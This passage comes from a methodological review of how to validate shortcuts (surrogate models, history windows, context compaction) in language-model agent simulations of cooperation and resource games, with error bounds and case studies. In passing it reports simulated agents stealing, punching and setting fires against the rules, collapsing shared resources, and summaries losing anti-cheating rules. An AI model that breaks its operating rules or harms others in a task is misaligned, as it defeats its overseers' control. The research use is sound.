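The reversal is possible because errors in a group can cancel or accumulate. A surrogate that is 10 points too generous in half of situations and 10 points too harsh in the other half may get the average right. One that is always 3 points too generous predicts each decision better but shifts the whole group in one direction. Whether this shift grows over time depends on whether the simulation amplifies small errors. A bound in Itkin's first paper makes this dependence precise.

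*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tension within the training of a single neural network. At one stage the network scored 0.843 on a standard accuracy measure, but the share of interactions in which it changed an agent's opinion differed from the language model's by 7.14 percentage points. Later in training, its accuracy was 0.835 and the gap was only 2.48 points. The paper suggests shortlisting versions of the network by accuracy and then choosing the one with the smallest gap. This is sensible, but it makes the gap part of the fitting, so the final test needs to use a different outcome.

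Good surrogates can't be told from bad ones if the model gave the same answer throughout the fitting data. In new runs that Itkin made for the second paper, all the training answers were identical for 9 of 23 combinations of model and question, so every surrogate for those combinations reduced to the same constant. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in all its Prisoner's Dilemma decisions in *The Memory Curse*, so a surrogate fitted to those runs would match them perfectly but contain no information about how the model responds to betrayal.

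### The right average from the wrong behaviour

The best evidence on cooperation comes from a study in which language models are the surrogates for people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment originally played by people. Each player occupied a position on a network and chose one action per round, which applied to all neighbours. The researchers compared nine models and continued with a version of Llama 4 because its overall cooperation was closest to people's, so some of the agreement between the model's average cooperation and people's comes from this selection.

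Cooperation among the Llama agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. On a regular grid where everyone had four neighbours, the agents cooperated in 29.1% of decisions and people in 36.8%. The resemblance is fair, but the 7.7-point gap would fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

Individual cooperation rates matched much less well. On the grid, their standard deviation was 17.0 points among people and 6.9 among the agents. On a second network, where the number of neighbours varied, simulated players who cooperated at random at the human average rate came closer to the human spread of individual rates than the language model did.

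The agents also responded differently to their neighbours than people did. After an agent cooperated on the grid, its probability of cooperating again typically differed by about 40 percentage points from the human figure for the same share of cooperating neighbours. After an agent defected, the relation between its next choice and its neighbours' cooperation was the reverse of that in people. Replacing 20% of the agents with random players reduced the 40-point error to about 26 points but did not correct the reversed relation.

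Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a model can be good enough to forecast an average but not to design interventions. To see why, suppose x is the share of agents who cooperated in the last round in each of three large populations, and a researcher then replaces 20% of each population with agents who always cooperate.

| Chance that an agent cooperates | Cooperation before | Cooperation among the original agents afterwards |
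|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.8x (follows others) | 50% | 72% |
| 0.5 (ignores others) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 − 0.8x (takes advantage of others) | 50% | 45% |

Before the intervention, these populations have indistinguishable average cooperation rates. Afterwards, cooperation among the original agents rises in one population and falls in another. A surrogate matched only on the average rate could therefore get even the direction of the intervention's effect wrong.

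### Lessons from ordinary agent-based models

Researchers have long built surrogates for simulations whose agents follow hand-written rules. These usually replace the whole simulation with a function that predicts the outcome from its settings. *Using Machine Learning to Emulate Agent-Based Simulations* (2020) notes that some researchers reserve "emulator" for surrogates that predict a full probability distribution. The distinction matters when runs with the same settings can end in either cooperation or collapse, because a single predicted value cannot represent both outcomes.

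In *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025), Norton, Bergman and colleagues warn that small errors can compound over time. Many statistical surrogates also assume that outcomes change smoothly, an assumption that fails at a tipping point. To handle tipping points, researchers have tried a two-step surrogate on common-pool resource and fishery models. It first predicts which regime a run will end in, such as survival or collapse, and then predicts the values within that regime.

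In *Modèles de Substitution pour les Modèles à base d'Agents*, Saves, Verstaevel and Gaudou (2025) ran Schelling's segregation model five times at each of 200 settings. They fitted surrogates to 50 settings and tested them on the other 150. At 16 of the 200 settings, some runs settled into a stable pattern and others did not. These settings lay close to the level of intolerance at which the usual outcome changes. For a resource game, test cases should likewise be densest near the stock level where survival becomes uncertain, with repeated runs at each one.

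### Replacing one agent, then several, then all

Graded replacement tests a surrogate by substituting it for the language model in increasing proportions within the simulation. Guan and colleagues ran a 10,000-agent opinion simulation with surrogates at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The opinion curves had similar shapes and turning points at every level, which is encouraging, but they judged this qualitatively and did not test cooperation. Their software assigns each decision, rather than each agent, to the language model or the surrogate. This is an easier test than replacing whole agents, because in a half-and-half run the language model can soon correct an odd choice by the surrogate.

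In a simulation of five agents fishing a lake, a researcher could replace one language-model agent with a surrogate, then three, then all five, choosing at random which agents to replace. After the first replacement, the researcher can compare the surrogate's catches with the baseline, along with the catches and messages of the four remaining language-model agents. A surrogate that matches the baseline catch but sends no messages may still change how the others behave.

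Passing an equivalence test with one surrogate in a group of five does not guarantee passing with all five replaced. If surrogates never punish overfishing, the four remaining language models can still punish it, and the fault may appear only once they have been replaced too. Each stage of replacement therefore needs its own equivalence test.

Graded replacement also needs a noise floor, which comes from replacing an agent with a fresh copy of the language model that has the same memory. For a positive control, the replacement is an agent that acts at random at the right average rate.

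The comparison should cover specific situations as well as averages, because important situations can be rare. If a betrayal comes just before 2% of decisions and the surrogate's cooperation rate is wrong by 50 points in those cases, the direct effect on average cooperation is only 1 point. The same error can also matter far more in one situation than in another. If five agents each take 11 tons of fish instead of 10 from a lake holding 100 tons, the remaining 45 tons grow back to 90. If the lake holds only 10 tons, the same extra ton per agent, 2 instead of 1, empties it.

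Researchers should choose the critical situations in advance, such as the round after a betrayal, a broken promise or a stock near collapse, and compare the surrogate with the language model in each. The surrogate's probabilities are known exactly, so only the language model needs sampling. For a cooperation rate near 50% and a 10-point margin, the comparison requires about 215 language-model answers per decision point.

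The replacement model needs a separate test on situations missing from its fitting data. Setting aside a random tenth of the recorded decisions is too easy a test, because the other nine tenths contain nearly identical situations. A better test sets aside whole runs or whole kinds of situation, such as every case where a long-standing partner defects.

Testing a surrogate on held-out situations can still miss those that arise only when agents interact. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, studied 17 agents that moved around a circle after reading where the others were. They fitted a surrogate for the language model under each of three ways of describing those positions. All three surrogates predicted the language model's choices well in constructed, held-out situations, but only one surrogate's fitting data adequately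 covered the situations that interacting agents reached. A revised version of that surrogate predicted new runs better on average, though not on every measure. The researchers stopped work on the other two before that test.

Researchers can fill such gaps by running the surrogates, recording the situations they reach, querying the language model for an action in each one, and refitting the surrogates with the new responses. They can repeat this until new runs stop producing unfamiliar situations. The final comparison should use fresh baseline runs, since the earlier ones helped shape the surrogates.

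## Why agreement over a short run may not last

Researchers who need a shortcut usually can't run the baseline at full length. They might compare the shortcut with the baseline over 50 rounds and then use the shortcut for 500. Agreement over the first 50 rounds can mislead them because the shortcut may not have taken effect yet, small errors may still be growing, collapses may be too rare to have appeared, or the agents may behave differently later.

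### Before the shortcut takes effect

Through round 11, an agent with a ten-round window sees the complete history, as a baseline agent does, so any difference between the two conditions is noise. A 20-round comparison therefore has only nine rounds in which the window can affect behavior. If the window lowers cooperation by 10 points in each of those rounds, the average over the whole run falls by only 4.5 points, and with enough runs the shortcut would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

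Compaction can start much later. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking compacted contexts, reports that Anthropic recommends triggering compaction at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. At 500 tokens per round, compaction would start between rounds 10 and 40 in the lower range and between rounds 100 and 200 in the higher one. According to Salle and colleagues, agent software typically compacts the context only when it is 90–95% full, which would be at about round 1,800 with a one-million-token window. Surrogate agents don't have this problem because they act from the first round.

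Including runs in which a shortcut never activates can make its effect look smaller. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, VG and PS (2026) tested their own company's compaction software on 100 programming tasks, with two sessions per task in each condition. In 102 of the 200 pairs, at least one session grew past the size that triggers compaction, and compaction raised the number of solved tasks from 42 to 54. In the other 98 pairs, where compaction never ran, the totals were 44 and 45. Averaging over all 200 pairs cut the apparent effect roughly in half, from 12 percentage points to 6.5.

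In a smaller experiment, compaction was set to trigger at 48,000 tokens, close to the limit of a 56,000-token window, so it ran in only 4 of 50 sessions. The agent solved 16 tasks, compared with 18 without compaction, but this close result is not evidence that compaction is harmless.

Analysing only the runs in which the shortcut took effect is not a reliable fix for this, because those runs are not a random sample. *DeLoop* (2026), a paper on agents that repeat completed actions, compares all full-history runs with only those summarized runs in which compression occurred. Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping rate was 2.9 times as high in the second group. Selection may explain some of that increase, because an agent stuck in a loop produces a longer history and is more likely to reach the trigger. VG and PS avoided this by keeping a pair if either session crossed the trigger. In GovSim, selection would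 have the opposite effect, because a collapse ends the run and only surviving groups reach a late trigger.

A check that covers only one compaction is also too short, because losses build up. In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, summaries kept losing rules after the tenth compaction, and by the thirtieth the average summary omitted 2.65 of the three rules against cheating. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores began to decline only around the eighth compaction, and GPT-5.4's had not declined after 16. A check with two or three compactions would have missed this difference between the models.

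A researcher can force more compactions into a short run by lowering the trigger. Suppose the full study has 500 rounds of 500 tokens each, a 50,000-token trigger and 2,000-token summaries. Compaction then happens five times, in rounds 100, 196, 292, 388 and 484. With a trigger of 6,500 tokens, it happens five times within 50 rounds. This is a slightly different shortcut, because most summaries condense nine new rounds instead of 96, and each compaction may lose less information. The summarizer must also allow such a low trigger, which Anthropic's service doesn't, because its minimum is 50,000 tokens.

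### How a small error can grow

Once the shortcut is active, its errors feed into later rounds. Itkin bounds how far they can accumulate. Let e_T be the gap between the shortcut and the baseline after T rounds, for example in the cooperation rate. Let ε be the largest error the shortcut can add in one round, and let L be the largest factor by which one round can multiply an existing gap. For example, if two groups that start a round 10 points apart always end it at most 9 points apart, L is 0.9.

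Each round multiplies the old gap by at most L and adds at most ε:

e_{t+1} ≤ ε + L · e_t

Both versions start from the same state, so the gap is at most ε after one round, ε + Lε after two, and so on. Adding up the series gives

e_T ≤ ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

When L = 1, the sum is Tε. The table shows the largest gap the bound allows if the shortcut adds at most one percentage point per round (ε = 0.01).

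| L | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | just under 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | no useful limit |
| 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.33 | no useful limit |

At L = 0.9 the gap can never exceed 0.10. At L = 1 it may grow by 0.01 every round, so after 100 rounds the bound allows any cooperation rate. At L = 1.05 the bound allows any rate after 37 rounds. But after five rounds the three cases differ by only a percentage point or two, so a very short comparison can hardly show which one applies.

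These figures are upper bounds rather than forecasts, because errors in different rounds can cancel and L describes the worst state the group could be in. But the bound assumes that ε stays the same throughout the run, which is doubtful for a summary that loses more with each compaction.

GovSim's lake, where the remaining fish double each month up to 100 tons, shows how much L depends on what the agents do. Suppose the lake is full and the five agents take one ton too many in a single month:

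- If they otherwise keep to a fixed quota of 10 tons each, the shortfall doubles every month. The stock goes from 100 to 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and the next quota empties the lake. Here L is 2.
- If they take half of whatever is in the lake, the stock stays at 98 tons, so L is 1.
- If they keep to 9 tons each, the lake refills to 100 tons the next month and the error disappears.

Under the second rule, a shortcut that caused the same one-ton error every month would lower the stock by 2 tons a month. A 12-month run would end with 76 tons in the lake and look healthy, but the fishery would collapse within four years.

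Itkin concludes that a one-round check is a sound guide when the dynamics are non-expanding (L ≤ 1), but he is concerned with how the error changes with the number of agents. L = 1 is not enough to support a claim about longer horizons, because the gap can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program may plan by feeding a learned model's predictions back into the model. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a bound of this kind, and the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that long sequences of predictions can amplify small errors very quickly unless the dynamics shrink them. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), however, points out that errors grow only in proportion to the horizon in the standard theory,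 and suggests that the faster growth seen in practice comes from measuring the one-step error in a way the theory doesn't support. Its main example is models that predict a single outcome instead of a probability for each possible outcome.

A similar linear bound applies to matched-context tests. Suppose that, at each round of the baseline runs, the distributions of the group's combined actions under full and compressed history are on average ε apart in total variation distance. In principle, one can pair the random draws of the two versions so that they first differ in any given round with probability at most ε. The probability that they have differed by round T is then at most Tε, so the probability of any outcome, including survival, differs by at most the same amount. This bound doesn't require a value for L. But with ε = 0.01, it is 0.20 after 20 rounds, and after 100 rounds it reaches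 1 and is useless. If each of ten agents contributes its own distance of 0.01, the bound is close to 1 after only ten rounds.

Averaging over the whole run understates how large a growing gap has become by the end. If the gap grows by one point per round, it reaches 20 points in round 20 but averages only 10.5 over the 20 rounds. The gap in totals, such as the group's total catch, can grow faster than the gap in any single round. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019), the bound on the error in total reward over H steps grows with H(H − 1)/2 when the model predicts one step at a time. Going from 20 rounds to 500 multiplies that bound by more than 650, the same factor as for the number of tokens used by full histories.

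### Collapses too rare to see

Some errors never show up as a gradual drift. Suppose a fishery has a fixed chance p of collapsing in each round and cannot recover. The share of runs that survive T rounds is (1 − p)^T. If p is 0.001 in the baseline and 0.004 under the shortcut, survival rates compare as follows:

| | Baseline | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Round 20 | 98% | 92% |
| Round 500 | 61% | 13% |

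With 15 runs of 20 rounds in each condition, there is about a 30% chance that none of the shortcut runs would collapse. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 217 runs per condition at round 20, but only about 13 at round 500.

Short runs without a collapse don't rule out frequent collapses in longer runs. Suppose 30 shortcut runs each last 50 rounds without collapsing, for a total of 1,500 rounds. The 95% upper limit on p, the probability of collapse per round, solves (1 − p)^1500 = 0.05, which gives about 0.002. At that rate, 63% of runs would collapse by round 500.

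Real designs leave even more room for late collapses to go unseen. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes shared-resource simulations limited to 50 rounds, with ten runs per condition, partly because most populations in preliminary runs had collapsed by about then. In one environment, DeepSeek-R1's populations often survived to the limit. Even if all ten runs in a condition did so, the chance of collapse could still be 0.6% per round, which would make 95% of runs collapse by round 500. The 50-round limit was reasonable for studying early collapse, but runs that short can't show that the surviving populations were stable.

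Groups may also collapse without warning. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim for 120 rounds instead of 12, without letting the agents talk. They gave the agents a method for using information they could all see to work out how to divide the resource. In ordinary rounds, the agents took almost exactly half the resource, which was the sustainable amount. Then, in a single round, they divided all of it among themselves. Half the runs had ended by round 12 in the pasture scenario and by round 28 in the pollution scenario.

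If the chance of this mistake were the same in every round, the pollution result would imply a chance of about 2.4% per round. About 74% of runs would still be going after GovSim's usual 12 rounds, but only about 5% after 120. This risk would not show up in average harvests from the ordinary rounds.

Short runs can still help if there are many of them. To rule out a collapse rate above 10% by round 500, a researcher needs 29 runs of 500 rounds without a collapse. If the chance of collapse is the same in every round, 285 runs of 50 rounds without a collapse give the same assurance. With full histories, these shorter runs use about a tenth as many history tokens in total. But the first 50 rounds cannot show that the chance of collapse stays the same afterwards.

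### What later rounds can change

Agents in two simulations could cooperate in 80% of decisions until round 60, after which one group stops cooperating and the other continues at the same rate forever. The first 50 rounds have the same distribution in both simulations, so no one could tell them apart even with ten thousand runs of 50 rounds. Extra runs reduce random error but add no information about later rounds. Chai and colleagues similarly argue that two histories with the same summary can't be told apart from the summary alone.

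Any conclusion about round 500 therefore needs an assumption linking that round to the ones observed. The usual assumption is that agents respond to a given situation the same way in round 300 as in round 30, and that the short runs already include the situations that matter later.

This assumption is easier to defend for a history window than for the baseline. If the prompt doesn't mention the round number, an agent with a ten-round window receives the same kind of prompt in round 300 as in round 30. The full-history agent's prompt is about ten times as long in round 300 as in round 30, and it includes experience from the rounds in between. If the agent keeps learning from that experience, the two versions may agree at first and diverge later, even though the shortcut behaves consistently.

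Groups can also change their own rules. In the 50-round simulations with DeepSeek-R1, agents at first quickly adjusted the norms they proposed for how hard to harvest, then cautiously raised the target after step 40. A 30-round comparison would have missed the second change. A shortcut that handles the first norm well may still fail with a later one, particularly if agents justify the new norm with events that the summary has dropped.

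A known end date changes agents' incentives because nobody can respond to a defection in the final round. When Yuan and colleagues ran the fishery for a known, fixed 120 rounds, agents using their method kept the resource at full capacity and then exhausted it near the end, which is the best strategy once preserving it has no further value. A run announced as lasting 20 rounds therefore gives agents different incentives from the first 20 rounds of a 500-round run. The short check should tell agents the same thing about the run's length as the full study does, and then stop without warning.

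Later contexts may also be longer than any the researcher has tested. At 500 tokens per round, the history reaches about 25,000 tokens by the end of a 50-round check and 250,000 by the end of a 500-round run. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about data, found that compaction lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 5.0) where the full transcript exceeded 60,000 tokens per call. A simulation growing at this rate would reach that length around round 120.

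Compaction can't be compared with the full history once that history exceeds the model's context window. When Chai and colleagues tested agents on recorded interactions of up to 256,000 tokens, the model succeeded in 59.5% of tasks with the full history and 15.8% with compaction. At one million tokens, it succeeded in 32% with compaction and a larger context allowance, but the full history no longer fitted, so the effect of compaction at that length is unknown.

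A short comparison cannot test whether agreement will last, so the researcher has to argue for that assumption on other grounds. Late changes may be unlikely in a particular simulation, but longer runs have produced reversals, which the next section describes.

### When short agreement does carry over

A short comparison is easiest to justify when the dynamics pull the group back to one stable state. In the earlier population, the share cooperating in the next round is 0.1 + 0.8x, where x is the share who cooperated in the last round, and cooperation settles at 50%. If a shortcut makes agents slightly more generous, so that the rule becomes 0.11 + 0.8x, cooperation settles at 55% instead.

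Each round shrinks the existing gap to 80% of its size, and the shortcut then adds one point to it. The gap is 3.4 points after five rounds and 4.9 after 20, and it never exceeds 5. In this population the final error equals the bound ε/(1 − L), so a 20-round comparison would reveal nearly all of it, and continuing to round 500 would add almost nothing.

The same pull makes the starting point matter less. If L is 0.9, a disturbance shrinks to about 12% of its original size after 20 rounds and to less than 1% after 50. If two versions agree after 50 rounds, and the shortcut was active for most of them, both have probably reached their long-run levels. Researchers can test for such a pull by disturbing a run and watching whether it returns.

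Yuan and colleagues' fishery is a partial example. Their method outperformed the alternatives over 12 rounds and kept its advantage when they extended the game to 120. The limit on the lake's size probably helped, because the lake refills completely whenever the agents leave more than half of its capacity, which erases the previous month's error. The 12-round comparison therefore identified the better method but understated its advantage.

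For agreement to last, the pull that corrects small errors has to work from every state the group can reach. One round of severe overfishing is enough to empty a lake that recovers from small errors, and the lake then stays empty. In the pasture and pollution scenarios, the same agents using the same method collapsed the shared resource in the same way.

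## What longer runs have shown

In 2024, Fontana and colleagues published the clearest case of a shortcut that matches its baseline early and diverges later. They had Llama 2 play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a scripted opponent that always defects. It played 100 games of 100 rounds with the complete history in its prompt, and another 100 games in which the prompt included only the last ten rounds.

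Llama 2 settled into defection after about 5 to 10 rounds, both with the complete history and with the ten-round window. With the complete history, it then began to cooperate again, and after about round 50 it cooperated fully with an opponent that had never cooperated. With the ten-round window, it kept defecting to the end.

A 20-round validation could easily have missed this, because a ten-round window takes effect only in round 12. Suppose that cooperation under the full history climbed in a straight line, from zero in round 10 to 100% in round 50. The gap between the two conditions would be as follows:

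| Rounds compared | Average gap in cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | 7 points |
| 16–20 | 20 points |
| 1–100 | about 70 points |
| 91–100 | 100 points |

With enough games, the 20-round average would pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. The researcher would conclude that Llama 2 learns to defect against a defector whether or not it sees the full history, which is wrong by the end of the 100-round games. Checking rounds 16 to 20 separately would show the gap opening, unless the recovery began slowly. Fontana and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared other window lengths, because they used only the last ten rounds of each game.

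Once ten rounds of mutual defection filled its window, the windowed agent read almost the same history every round and had no new reason to stop defecting. Something about the length or content of the full history brought cooperation back. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 leans towards positive ideas, and so towards cooperation, and that it uses long prompts poorly, but they didn't test either explanation.

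When quizzed during 100-round games against a random opponent, the models answered most kinds of question about the rules and earlier rounds correctly 80% to 100% of the time. Those are averages over whole games, so they could hide a decline in later rounds. A model that can report what is in its history may still act on it badly, so a quiz cannot replace comparing decisions.

The other two models' cooperation did not vary with the length of the window. Llama 3 kept defecting with the full history, and GPT-3.5 moved towards defection much more slowly. The reversal therefore appeared in one of the three models, all now old, against one opponent that never reacts. This proves that late divergence can happen but gives little indication of how often to expect it.

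### Late change and late divergence

Cooperation can change late in a run even when a shortcut is working correctly. If the baseline and shortcut groups both collapse in round 60, the shortcut has worked, even though a 50-round study would have missed the collapse. A shortcut run can also drift away from a baseline that stays steady for 500 rounds, because its summary loses a little more detail each time. In the Llama 2 games, the baseline changed but the shortcut run did not.

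Those games are the only direct evidence here of late divergence between a shortcut and its baseline. *The Memory Curse* compared windows over 500 rounds, but its published cooperation rates are averages over whole runs. The remaining studies looked at cooperation over longer periods without comparing a shortcut with a baseline, so they can't show that a shortcut fails late. But they do show when cooperation can change, and a comparison that stops before such a change doesn't test whether the shortcut reproduces it.

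The problem predates language models. Galán and Izquierdo (2005) re-ran Axelrod's simulation of how social norms form for far longer than he had, and reached different conclusions. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the longer runs needed no model calls. Researchers who use language models can rarely afford the calls needed to check their own results this way.

### Runs that stop at a limit

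The 50-round limit in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* is long enough for a typical group, since most trial populations had collapsed by then, but it cuts off the groups that cooperate longest. When the resource regrew quickly, groups of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 agents typically lasted about 30 rounds, while groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the limit.

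When runs stop at round 50, average survival times understate the difference between models because they count groups that are still going as if they had collapsed. If DeepSeek-R1's groups would have lasted 200 rounds, their lead over GPT-4o would be about 170 rounds, but the limit would shrink it to 20. A shortcut could also cut survival from 200 rounds to 60 without changing the measured average. Statistical methods for survival data avoid counting these runs as collapses by recording them as "still alive at round 50", but they can't recover what would have happened afterwards.

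Survival time also combines opposite failures. A run ended when the stock fell below a threshold or when the first agent starved. Smaller models that started out altruistic sometimes harvested so little that an agent starved, while other groups took too much and depleted the stock. A baseline and a shortcut could therefore have the same average survival time for opposite reasons, so researchers comparing them should record why each run ended.

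Before using language models, the researchers tested their simulation with rule-based agents, running many conditions 100 times. When penalties for overharvesting were weak, behaviour could look stable at first and diverge only after the stock had run down, even though the cause had been building from the start. In a resource game, a short comparison should therefore cover the stock as well as harvest decisions, because a small difference in the stock may be the only early sign. The researchers acknowledge that their short horizons may underrepresent how norms develop in the long run.

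### GovSim at ten times its usual length

Yuan and colleagues extended GovSim from 12 rounds to 120 and compared their own reasoning method with two others, CFD and HypMinds, in the fishery. Under CFD, agents are instructed to reject any choice that rests on an arbitrary convention. Under HypMinds, each agent forms and tests hypotheses about the other agents' strategies.

Over the usual 12 rounds, the results were:

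| Method | Average share of the 12 rounds survived | Average total catch |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 99.0% | 550 tons |
| CFD | 84.2% | 525 tons |
| HypMinds | 80.7% | 448 tons |

After 12 rounds, the standard errors for the total catch were 10 tons for Yuan and colleagues' method and 23 tons for CFD, so the two are hard to tell apart on that measure. The difference was clear over 120 rounds, when groups using Yuan and colleagues' method still had a full lake near the end and groups using the other two methods had lost theirs earlier. There was already some sign of this in the survival results after 12 rounds, so whether the short run was misleading depended on which outcome the researcher chose.

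The survival curve for the best method also falls at the end, but only because the agents knew when the game would end and harvested everything that was left. Catching all the fish in the final round yields 100 tons instead of the sustainable 50. This raises the largest possible total from 600 tons to 650, or 8%, in a 12-round game, and from 6,000 to 6,050, or less than 1%, in a 120-round game. End-game harvesting therefore has little effect on the total catch in a long run, but it can still cause a group that cooperated for 119 rounds to be classified as one that "did not survive".

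A full lake just before a collapse is not enough to identify an end game, because the mistaken collapses in the pasture and pollution scenarios also started from a healthy resource. Those collapses often came long before the end, so researchers also need to check the timing. They can avoid the ambiguity by not announcing the final round. The distinction also matters for shortcuts, because if a summary omits the number of rounds left, agents may skip the end game and appear more cooperative only because they no longer know when the run ends.

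### Fifteen days in five simulated towns

The longest runs by calendar time are in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated town has more than 40 locations, where agents talk, trade credits, propose laws and vote on them. Agents can also steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings, although the rules forbid it. Agents that run out of energy die. The researchers ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same starting conditions, and varied only the language model.

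| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Punches, thefts and arson |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose almost steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose quickly until all agents had died, within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few |
| All four models mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds had visibly diverged within the first week and that the broad outcome of each was essentially fixed by then. They conclude that it looks feasible to predict long-run outcomes from early data. If so, a one-week comparison might be enough to validate a shortcut for a much longer run.

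The evidence for this is thin. Akkil and colleagues identified the divergence after the fact and did not test forecasts on new runs. The Grok world had already ended by day four, so its first week includes the outcome and can't be used to predict it. The mixed world is something of a counterexample, because extending its early crime curve would have predicted far more crime than occurred. They suggest that the behaviour had subsided on its own or that the agents had developed some restraint. A simpler possible explanation is that seven of the ten agents died, leaving fewer to commit crimes. The crime rate per living agent would help distinguish these explanations.

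The early differences between the five worlds also don't show whether a shortcut that resembles its baseline early on will continue to do so. Those worlds ran on different models and separated within a week. A shortcut and its baseline use the same model and may look alike at first, then separate in the third week.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. Akkil and colleagues ran each world "several times" and report that the broad behaviour was consistent, but their figures come from one representative run per world. They don't give the number of repeats or the spread between them, so readers can't compare the difference between two worlds with the variation between runs of the same world. They say they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. They also work at Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, so they have an interest in concluding that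 short tests miss important behaviour. They have released the prompts and the logs of the representative runs, so outsiders can at least check those.

These are not baseline runs either, because each agent has to look up older events instead of having them all in view. Its memory consists of a searchable record of events, a diary of its own summaries and a list of labels for its relationships. Some of what happened over the 15 days may therefore reflect this memory design. Running the same model in the same town with a different memory design would test that, and would also test directly for late divergence.

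Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. This could be chance, because there was only one reported run of each world and the mixed one had only three Grok agents. But if living among calmer agents caused the difference, replacing some agents with surrogates could gradually change how the rest behave.

### Learning across many short games

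Late change can also happen between games. Suppose two people play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and know when it ends. If both expect a defection in round 10, when no one can retaliate, they have no reason to cooperate in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. People seldom play this way at first, but they learn to over many games, and the first defection moves earlier. If it moves from round 10 to round 8 and both players defect from then on, cooperation falls from 90% to 70%. A researcher who ran only one game would not see this change.

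Mao and colleagues (2017) followed people through repeated games of this kind for about a month. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites that experiment as evidence that "resilient cooperators", people who keep cooperating after a partner defects, can keep cooperation from unravelling. In its version for language models, five agents play repeated cycles of ten matches, one for each possible pair, with ten rounds per match. The researchers instruct none, 40% or all of the agents to be resilient cooperators. For each match, they record the round in which each agent first defects, or 11 if it never does, and check whether that round gets earlier from one cycle to the next.

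This is a better measure of slow change than the cooperation rate because it shows where in the match cooperation breaks down. But the design has a weakness that matters for anyone using summaries. Agents see the full record of the current match, but only anonymous totals of how often players cooperated and defected in earlier ones. Ten defections in final rounds look the same in these totals as ten scattered throughout, so an agent can't learn from experience, as people do, that partners tend to defect at the end. It could still work this out by reasoning backwards from the last round.

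If agents in this design kept cooperating over many cycles, either the model or the memory could be the cause. Adding the average round of first defection to the totals would help separate the two and take very few extra tokens. A summary for any game with a known end should include this timing, since the late change depends on it.

Jung and colleagues also found that a short reminder to maximize the total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models more willing to cooperate with partners who cooperated. They tested small open models (roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters), so larger ones may not need the reminder. In models that do need it, some play that looks short-sighted is due to how the prompt describes the future.

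### Rankings that mostly held

Longer runs don't always overturn the results of shorter ones. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied ten agents who each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to finish their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece, and the researchers prompted every agent to maximize the group's revenue. The main experiment lasted 20 rounds, and the researchers repeated it with 10 and 30.

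The table gives the tasks completed as a share of a nominal maximum of ten per round.

| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 80.5% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6% | 42.2% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 37.6% | 40.9% |
| o3-mini | 54.8% | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0% | 31.1% | 25.9% |
| o3 | 15.2% | 17.2% | 26.7% |
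| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.0% | 5.9% | 3.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and GPT-4.1-mini last at every length. Kendall's tau, calculated from these figures, is 0.79 between the rankings at 10 and 20 rounds, 0.86 between 10 and 30, and 0.79 between 20 and 30. All three exceed 0.667, the threshold that the translation study set for the lower end of its confidence interval. A researcher who wanted only a rough ranking could have stopped after ten rounds.

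The middle of the ranking was less stable. DeepSeek-R1 went from second to fourth and back to second, and o3-mini went from fifth to third to fourth. The gaps between models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 41 points after 10 rounds and by 61 after 30, so an estimate of how much better one model cooperates than another would have depended on the length of the run.

Longer runs probably don't pass through DeepSeek-R1's dip. Its 20-round runs completed 84 tasks on average and its 30-round runs 215. If the longer runs had also completed only 84 tasks by round 20, they would have needed 131 in the last ten rounds, when a scripted policy of perfect cooperation added only about 110. Either the longer runs went better from early on or chance explains much of the gap, which is a serious possibility because the 95% interval for the 20-round average is 53 to 116 tasks. The prompt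 also states the total number of rounds, so a 20-round run is not equivalent to the first 20 rounds of a 30-round run.

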